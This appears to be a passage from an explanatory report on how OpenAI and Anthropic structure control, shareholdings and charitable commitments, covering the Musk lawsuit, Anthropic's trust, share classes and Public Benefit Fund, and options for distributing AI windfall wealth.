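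Like Harbour, a foundation can't make employees stay, even if it can appoint every director. The new conditions do little to change this, though OpenAI's shareholders, including many of its staff, now have more to lose if the company collapses.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the foundation up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. The full $150 billion would have almost doubled the foundation's assets.

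OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, but his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that he had not known of any breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

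The verdict left the new structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The donor who objected to OpenAI changing a public commitment lost because of a time limit on claims. A time limit would also help Harbour defend its contract against Tarn's shareholders. Donors who want to enforce a commitment should get its terms in writing and act as soon as the company starts to change them.

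### What the foundation has paid out

The non-profit gave away little before the conversion. OpenAI's tax filings show grants of $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024, and the non-profit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026.

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in assets, more than any other American charity. It had $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing reported in The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations. In the eight months before the December 2026 report, it approved another $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars, according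 to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news summary.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| The same pace over a full year | $1.5 billion | 0.9% |

The 2025 figure is a poor guide to the foundation's future giving, because the foundation held the new shares for only the last two months of that year. Almost all the money came from a single $40.5 million round in December. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) traces that round to a promise OpenAI made in July, before the conversion. The 2026 figure is more informative. The foundation pledged $1 billion in March (Fortune, 2026), and by December it had approved that much but had not yet paid it all out. At $1.5 billion a year, the $25 billion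 commitment would take almost 17 years to fulfil.

American law generally requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The foundation is exempt because it still counts as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. This status also exempts it from the 20% limit on a private foundation's stake in a business. There are good reasons not to demand 5% immediately, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and a new staff can't choose $8 billion of good grants in a few months, but these reasons will be much weaker in a few years.

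The foundation now has three programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Its projects include public health data, as well as weather forecasts or other AI predictions for small farmers. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the work on resilience. The smaller grants go through the People-First AI Fund, which supports AI literacy and economic opportunity through community groups. The fund gave out another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned to give $50 million more later in the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Some other non-profits worry about the foundation's independence from the company, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports.

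In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it has not set a date. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares. The foundation's right to choose the company's directors comes from the Class N shares, so it could sell ordinary stock without losing control. Selling 3% of a $200 billion holding in a year would raise $6 billion before costs, four times the foundation's current annual rate of approvals.

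## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a fund that holds shares

Anthropic has put votes and shares in separate bodies, whereas the OpenAI Foundation holds both. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but has no claim on its money. Its Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October 2026, holds shares but has no votes. Anthropic owns the fund, and nobody outside the company has a right to anything in it yet. The German engineering company Bosch also separates votes from profits, but an independent foundation has the claim on its profits.

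### The trust and its trustees

An early version of the trust appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. When Anthropic published the finished design in 2023, it explained that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating, but the general public can't, even though an AI company's decisions might affect it enormously. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are allowed to consider the public, but Anthropic wanted a shareholder with a reason to insist that they do. It expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and focus on extreme events, such as the risk of a new model causing a catastrophe.

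The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it needs no beneficiaries. It owns one share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors but never pays a dividend. The trust's purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company balances that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people it affects. A purpose this broad gives a court little to enforce, so the choice of trustees matters more than the trust's wording.

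Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new members since. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that they do this by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. These four trustees'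 backgrounds support this, whereas the first trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. But a former GiveWell manager and a former central banker are good choices for overseeing how a company gives away billions of dollars. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic emphasised how his experience would help it respond to AI's effects on workers.

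According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who described the trust's design, the company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust agreement. The public has no such right. Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of the board, so large shareholders are more likely to sue. But they have a stronger motive to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who are too lenient with the company.

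### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The table follows the description of its shares in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version before the company set its share price. The "general vote" covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on money |
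|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and also the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | None |
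| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Investors bought shares even though Anthropic had warned in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files before listing, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering covered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same time. Five of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion in total after costs. The sale is evidence against Variant's argument that locking up control makes it harder to raise money, at least for a company in such demand, though a start-up could not count on the same treatment.

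The founders' single Class F share separates their votes from their wealth. They own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 9% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Selling new shares does not dilute the Class F vote either. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

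### Who elects the board

The board has seven seats. The trust fills three on its own, and in practice the founders fill another three through the general vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one of the directors now elected in the general vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The listing therefore moved that seat from outside investors to the founders.

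The trust elects a majority of the board, but that majority depends on the seventh director. Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a profitable model and the other three want to release it. If the seventh seat is filled, that director decides. If the committee has rejected every nominee and the seat is empty, the board splits three to three. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive could break a tie. If the new charter keeps that rule, an empty seat favours the founders, because Dario Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive.

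A similar vacancy occurred in 2026. The trust had gained the right to elect four directors in February, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, and loops urged the trustees to fill it. While it was empty, the trust's directors did not outnumber the others.

Because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trustees have to notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee.

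Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its structure also protects them from investors who might want faster profits. When the Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's Class T share has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which could take decades.

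### How the founders and employees could override the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could agree on changes to the trust with the board or with the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that it might not get right the first time.

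Anthropic's charter before the listing did not contain the override. As loops pointed out, turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

The listing gives the founders and employees the important votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that they can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders have their Class F share, and the new Class E stock seems designed to give employees a vote on such questions. Neither group can overrule the trust alone, and outside investors can't do so in their place.

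Suppose the trustees elect directors who hold back a new model for a year, and Anthropic's value falls by half. Amazon and Google would lose the most, but their Class N shares have no vote. The founders and employees could remove the trust's check on the company. They know much more about the model than most investors do, and many of them joined because of the company's mission. But they also have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so they stand to profit from removing the check.

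The override may weaken the trust less than it seems to, because employees would have power without it. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal, but they helped to reverse it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat even without Class E stock. A formal vote at least requires employees to reach a set threshold, and it lets them act without destroying the company.

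Outsiders have complained more about secrecy than about the override itself. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque. In October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. These requests are reasonable, since nobody can judge an override without knowing how many votes it takes.

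### The fund's 5% and the steps above it

The trust can influence what Anthropic does with its money only by choosing directors. The company plans to give some of that money away through its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised the fund 5% of the company's shares, "subject to stockholder approval". The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic presented this as an alternative to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives.

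On 21 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic still needed shareholder approval. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it had already contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares to the fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading by a website that discloses it is built with Anthropic's model Claude, found no mention of a shareholder vote in the filing. Shareholders may still have approved the contribution, because a private Delaware company's shareholders can do so in writing without a meeting.

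The fund's shares made up 5% of Anthropic as of 30 June, counting options and other rights to shares. Anthropic has issued many new shares since then. At the listing, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 18 billion shares at $83 each, so the fund's stake had already fallen to about 4.7%.

The baseline for further contributions is the $83 listing price. The October announcement left it unclear whether each 50% step starts from the baseline or from the previous step. The S-1, as Token Runner quotes it, measures each step from "the prior share price milestone", so the steps compound, with the first at $124.50, the second at $186.75 and the third at about $280.

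If m is the share price divided by $83, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, the most the fund could hold is:

compounding steps: 5% + 2% × floor(ln m ÷ ln 1.5)

equal steps: 5% + 2% × floor(2 × (m − 1))

| Share price | Multiple of $83 | Ceiling if steps compound | Ceiling if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $249 | 3 | 9% | 13% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
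| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

At three times the baseline, the price has passed two compounding steps, so the ceiling is 9%. With equal steps of $41.50, there would have been four increases and the ceiling would be 13%. At three times the baseline and with its present number of shares, Anthropic would be worth about $4.5 trillion, so the difference of four percentage points would be worth about $180 billion.

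The ceilings are slightly too high because each contribution also increases the total number of shares. Two full contributions would raise the fund's stake from 4.7% to about 8.4% if Anthropic issued no other shares, but it will probably issue many.

The announcement referred to the company's value, but the S-1 uses the share price. This is a weakness because growth from selling new shares doesn't count towards a step.

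The test for each step is better designed. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the contribution must also be above it. A brief spike would not count, and the price could fall later without the fund losing its shares. OpenAI's warrant instead depends on the price at the end of 15 years. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Even if they rose above $124.50 in early December and stayed there, the first step could not come before April 2027.

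The schedule resembles a windfall function, since the public's part rises as the company becomes more successful. But a company that has signed a windfall clause owes the money, while Anthropic's board "may, in its discretion" contribute up to 2% at each step, or nothing. It can decide after seeing how large the sums are. At the first step, 2% would be about 360 million shares worth $45 billion.

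### A company that owns its own shares

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. This is an unusual way to give shares to the public, because the shares stay with the company for now.

Suppose Tarn, the invented software company with 10 million shares at $40, creates an LLC called Tarn Giving and issues 500,000 new shares to it. On paper, Tarn Giving has $20 million. But Tarn owns Tarn Giving, so it now owns a claim on itself. If Tarn pays a dividend of $1 a share, Tarn Giving's $500,000 stays in the group. The founder, pension fund and staff still have the whole economic value of the company.

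This changes if Tarn Giving donates the shares to Harbour, the invented charity. Outside owners then hold 10.5 million shares, each worth about $38.10 instead of $40. Harbour's shares are worth about $19 million, and that value comes from the other shareholders. But if Tarn's directors change their minds before the donation, they can close Tarn Giving and cancel the shares it holds, and the other shareholders' shares will still be worth $40 each.

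According to the S-1 passages quoted by Token Runner, the shares in Anthropic's fund are legally outstanding, but they do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes while a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. The fund may donate or sell the shares. If it sells them, the cash will also belong to a subsidiary of Anthropic until the fund passes it on.

The fund can't rely on dividends to pay recipients. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of dividends "There Will Be No Dividends", and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market "asking investors for patience" while it burns through billions of dollars. The fund will therefore have to give away shares or sell them. It holds three quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record offering, so selling them quickly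 would push down the price. Once the fund transfers its Class N shares to an unrelated owner, they should generally become ordinary Class A shares, which a charity could sell on the stock market.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity because an LLC can switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. A charity can do some of this, but it has to show that each payment serves a charitable purpose. If AI put millions of well-paid people out of work, an LLC could pay all of them without first checking who was poor enough to qualify for charity. This flexibility is an advantage, but Anthropic could have kept much of it while giving the LLC independent managers from the start.

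### Who could enforce Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays and to whom until the board approves a governance structure. In October, Anthropic promised to describe that structure "in the coming months".

Hardly anyone could force the board to act. Anthropic has not promised the money to any particular charity, so no charity can sue for it. An attorney general supervises charitable assets, but shares held by an ordinary LLC don't become charitable just because its owner plans to be generous. This is the biggest difference from OpenAI, whose foundation is a separate charity that owns its shares and answers to two attorneys general.

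Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with about 23,000 shares, worth $2 million at the November price, can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. But the directors would reply that the S-1 left contributions to their discretion. Investors who say the announcement misled them would struggle to show a loss, because every share that stays in the fund saves them money.

The trust has the best chance of making Anthropic keep its promise, because it can replace directors who never pay anything out. But it has no duty to insist on any particular amount, controls only three seats outright, and has to consider shareholders' financial interests. The trustees could still do a great deal by asking for a timetable before they re-elect a director.

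The founders' financial interest in the decision is smaller than it looks. They own about 9% of Anthropic, so a $45 billion contribution at the first step would eventually cost them about $4 billion. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, about $3.3 billion of that is money they would have given to charity anyway, and the main difference is that the fund would choose the causes instead of the founders.

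Anthropic could make the promise much stronger without changing the amount. It could transfer the 5% to an organisation with its own board, or sign a contract with such an organisation setting dates for the transfers. It could also replace "may" with "shall" in the rule for the later steps. These changes would all be cheaper before the shares reach $124.50 than after.

### The founders' and employees' pledges

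Anthropic said in October that "roughly 20%" of its shares would go to the public good. Only 5% of the company's shares were a new commitment. The rest consisted of pledges by the founders and employees and the company's match for employees' donations. Anthropic gave no breakdown, but published estimates allow a rough one.

| Part | Shares | Portion of the company at 30 June | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
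| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | $70 billion |
| Founders' pledges | 1,344 million | 7.9% | $112 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | $20 billion |
| Company match | 558 million | 3.3% | $46 billion |
| Total | 2,991 million | 17.7% | $248 billion |

The founders' row counts 80% of each founder's roughly 240 million shares. The figures for the employees' pledges and the match are TechCrunch's estimates, as reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The total is a little below 20%, perhaps because the estimates missed some shares or Anthropic counted them differently.

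The largest part, the founders' pledge, is also the least binding. The seven founders pledged 80% of their shares when they started the company. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) based the estimate on the last private share price. Less than a month later, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, using the listing price. But the S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and each can withdraw at any time.

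They also can't sell most of their shares yet. Their lockup, a period after a listing when existing owners may not sell, lasts up to a year, although some shares could be released after about six months. An owner can give shares away and still keep the votes attached to them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that papers filed with the S-1 show Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

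About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each that newer employees donate. A longer-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares therefore produces a total gift of 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. The match follows a formula in a written plan, so the board has much less discretion over it than over the fund.

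Anthropic recorded a $541 million expense for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg presented this as a cost to shareholders. The expense reflects shares that Anthropic gave or expected to give, not cash payments.

Employees choose their own recipients, so these donations follow no common plan. Many go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that make grants on the donor's recommendation. The donor can't take the money back, but no law requires the account to pay out a minimum each year. Shares can therefore leave Anthropic permanently long before a working charity receives anything.

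### What Anthropic has paid so far

Anthropic has not announced any payment from the Public Benefit Fund or a date for the first one. The fund was only seven weeks old in early December, so this is not yet a bad sign.

The company has made smaller commitments from its own budget:

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs | $200 million |
| Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits | $150 million |
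| Bay Area nonprofits, until the end of 2027 | $50 million |

Together they total $400 million, about 0.6% of the fund's value at the listing price. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local organisations, and a spokesperson confirmed that it did not come from the fund. Some of the spending also helps Anthropic's business, since Claude Corps teaches nonprofits to use AI. Anthropic has given another $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for political spending such as this.

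More money should start to move in 2027. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, and the founders must wait longer for most of theirs. All these promises are in shares, so their value will change in the meantime. Between the first day of trading and 23 November, the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion, a drop 30 times as large as the three commitments in the table combined.

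## Choosing who receives the money and who hands it out

Anthropic's fund held shares worth about $70 billion at the listing price, and the board has yet to decide who should get them. The money could go to everyone in the world, workers who lose their jobs to AI, people in the company's home country, charities, or public goods such as medical research. The choice can change what each person gets by a factor of hundreds.

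### The same money divided among different groups

The table assumes 8.3 billion people in the world and 343 million in the United States. The number of displaced workers is invented.

| Recipients | $100 billion a year | $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | $12 each | $120 each |
| The poorest tenth of the world | $120 each | $1,200 each |
| Everyone in the United States | $290 each | $2,900 each |
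| 10 million displaced workers | $10,000 each | $100,000 each |

Anthropic's whole fund could give everyone in the world a single payment of about $8. Even a trillion dollars a year, slightly more than the company with $6 trillion in profits would owe under the 2020 schedule, comes to only $120 per person. That would barely matter to most Americans, but it is 40 days' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. The case for starting with the poorest is therefore strong unless the sums become much larger.

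Displaced workers have a different claim, because they have lost something to AI, but they are hard to identify. If a translation agency buys Tarn's software and stops hiring, the graduate it would have hired has lost a job without being laid off. The Progressive Policy Institute is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes, so workers would not have to prove what caused their own losses. The project is one of 14 that received grants in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

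The home country can argue that its taxpayers helped pay for the research and education behind AI. But the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's people (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*), so many of those who lose work will live elsewhere. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, expects automation to threaten the export jobs that poorer countries have relied on to develop, and those countries have the least tax revenue to offset the loss.

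Charities and research can achieve things that small cash payments can't. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that preventing malaria and treating parasitic worms did more good per dollar than giving cash. They also noted that people who receive cash are unlikely to spend enough of it on public goods. A hundred billion dollars is more than 50 times what the Novo Nordisk Foundation allocated in 2025. A new vaccine could help billions of people, but it wouldn't help them with immediate expenses such as rent.

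### Principles and plans for distribution

The 2020 report gave four principles for distributing a windfall. The spending should be effective, which in the broadest sense means doing the most good per dollar. The people in charge should be accountable, so they can't divert the money to narrow interests. The arrangement should be legitimate, giving everyone it is meant to help some voice. It also has to be acceptable to the companies, or they won't sign.

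These principles conflict. The most effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere may object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested guaranteeing every country a set amount, which would win support at some cost in lives saved. They also sketched three possible distributors:

- **A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund**, whose expert managers would make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country, and no country could receive more than a fixed amount.
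- **A Windfall Trust**, with every living person as an equal beneficiary. It could also use its money to buy the company, which would return some of the windfall to investors.
- **An AI for Good Fund**, with separate teams using AI to advance the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on its oversight body.

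The expert fund would probably do the most good, but it gives the public the least say. The trust gives everyone a legal claim, but that would let eight billion people sue the trustees, who might spend much of their time defending lawsuits.

The second sketch is close to the original plan of the Windfall Trust organisation, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, calls the payments a "global dividend" and imagines an income floor that starts with the poorest communities, then rises and spreads as the money grows. Paying $10 a month to 100 million very poor people would cost $12 billion a year before expenses, so a single large company could fund the first stage.

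Yelizarova compares two existing dividends. Alaska pays its residents a yearly sum from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but the state can cut it when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their right to the money. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. A global fund would need something closer to the Cherokee model, because most of its recipients could not vote out the people who cut their payments.

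CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* now describes the Windfall Trust as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare. One of OpenAI's August grants supports the trust's working groups on economic policy. The trust also helped with a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. When asked which regions an AI wealth fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty.

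In a survey about what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. Yet 67% wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people, while 9% wanted it to go through government grants or services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them, since 56% of respondents distrusted their own government. The survey recruited people online, so it excluded those without reliable internet access, who include many of the poorest. Two thirds of respondents were under 35.

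### Paying now or holding the shares

A fund with $100 billion in shares could give everything away this year, or it could sell 4% a year and continue indefinitely if its returns replace what it sells. Selling 4% would raise $4 billion a year, which is 48 cents for each person in the world or about $12 for each American.

Paying early is better when help can't wait, because a larger fund in 2040 can't help a child who dies of malaria this year. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also warn that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves if AI takes most jobs, so a fund that pays out too late could miss the years when they need it most.

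The best reason to hold AI shares is that they should be worth most when AI replaces the most workers. O'Keefe and colleagues noted this advantage in a proposal for a "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would own AI companies on behalf of the public. But the fund's shares could still be worth little when many people lose their jobs. Competition could push the price of AI so low that it replaces millions of workers while its developers earn very little, or the profits could go to chipmakers whose shares the fund does not own.

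A fund could also tie its payments to economic conditions. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that dividend formulas might respond to job losses or a fall in labour's share of income. For example, a fund might pay out 2% of its assets in an ordinary year and 10% when unemployment passes a set level. Recipients would then know when to expect help, and trustees could not keep delaying payments to wait for a better time.

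A fund that owns shares in only one company takes a risk it could avoid. Suppose investors expect one of five AI developers to reach $1 trillion and the other four to fail. Each is equally likely to win, so each is worth $200 billion today. A fund with $20 billion in one developer has a 20% chance of ending up with $100 billion and an 80% chance of nothing. A fund that spreads the same money evenly across all five is certain to end up with $20 billion. A laid-off worker needs the payment whichever company wins, so the second fund is much better for that worker.

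Spreading the money across other investments means selling shares, and large sales push down the price. Suppose Harbour, the invented charity, owns 1 million Tarn shares, and investors trade 50,000 a day. Selling a tenth of that each day would take Harbour 200 trading days, or nearly ten months. If it sells everything at once and gets $34 a share instead of $40, it loses $6 million. Harbour could avoid some of these sales by swapping Tarn shares with a charity that owns shares in Kestrel, Tarn's rival.

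Selling shares can also mean giving up control. If Harbour owned 52% of Tarn's voting shares, selling a twentieth of its stake would end its majority, so it might keep shares it ought to sell. A separate special share that carries control, like the OpenAI Foundation's, removes this conflict.

### Company, trust or government

Whoever hands out the money needs a reason to keep paying when it would be easier to stop.

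| | Company | Independent trust | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Its own profits or shares | Whatever companies give it | Taxes on every company it can reach |
| Who chooses recipients | Directors | Trustees, within the trust's purpose | Elected politicians |
| Who can object | Shareholders | An enforcer, through the courts | Voters |
| Where the money goes | Anywhere | Anywhere | Mainly to its own residents |

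A company can act quickly and change course as it learns, and Anthropic wants that flexibility in case direct payments turn out to be needed. But a company will be tempted to fund causes that help its business. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed letting a company count free AI services towards what it owed their AI for Good Fund, but only if the fund had asked for them. Without such a condition, a company could meet a billion-dollar obligation with subscriptions that cost it very little to supply.

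A trust can be legally bound to its purpose, but a few trustees would decide on behalf of billions of people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that AI companies create stakeholder councils with rotating members drawn from experts and the public. A trust could use one too. In the organization's survey, 52% of respondents wanted a small expert team to run a new global fund, but 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund reached global scale. More of them wanted its members chosen for expertise than elected.

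A government has a great advantage because it can collect money from companies that wouldn't volunteer it. Suppose five companies each earn $400 billion and one has promised to give away 10%. The promise raises $40 billion, while a 10% tax on all five raises $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected companies to comply with taxes more reliably than with a private contract. But they doubted that countries would agree on a tax whose proceeds went to the whole world. They also thought that a company with a windfall would have enormous resources to lobby against a new tax. A clause signed before the windfall might avoid that lobbying.

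### Public shareholdings

A government can own part of a company instead of taxing it more. In a year when a company pays out all its profit, a 20% tax and a 20% non-voting shareholding bring in similar amounts. If the company reinvests everything, it can shrink its tax bill, but the public's shares should become more valuable. Shares are therefore a good way to share in the gains of AI developers that spend everything they earn on computing, as long as the public can wait for its money.

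Sam Altman proposed in 2021 that large American companies give shares to a public fund that would pay all citizens. OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with its plan for a public wealth fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the plan, arguing that wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots".

Hale's (2026) *'It would make 'em rich'* reported that President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies in June. The next month, Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* described Altman's plan for leading developers to give the government 5% of their shares. OpenAI had discussed donating a 1% to 5% stake with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

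If the shares were donated, a government that already runs a deficit would not have to borrow to buy them, but a 5% stake would pay each person little. With Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion and OpenAI $852 billion, 5% of both is about $118 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each American would get about $14 a year.

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would give the public a stake ten times as large, or half of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and pay every American about $1,000 a year from an expected 5% dividend. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person, but a dividend that high is doubtful. Nvidia, far more profitable than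 any AI developer, pays out only about 0.6% of its November market value in dividends each year, and Anthropic is unlikely to pay any soon.

The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce a 50% stake to 30% in a decade. The sales threshold also creates a sudden jump, like the one that marginal rates prevent in a windfall function. If the rule applied to companies whose sales passed $200 million later, Tarn would have to issue 10 million new shares to the government as soon as it reached that level, which would reduce the founder's stake from 60% to 30%.

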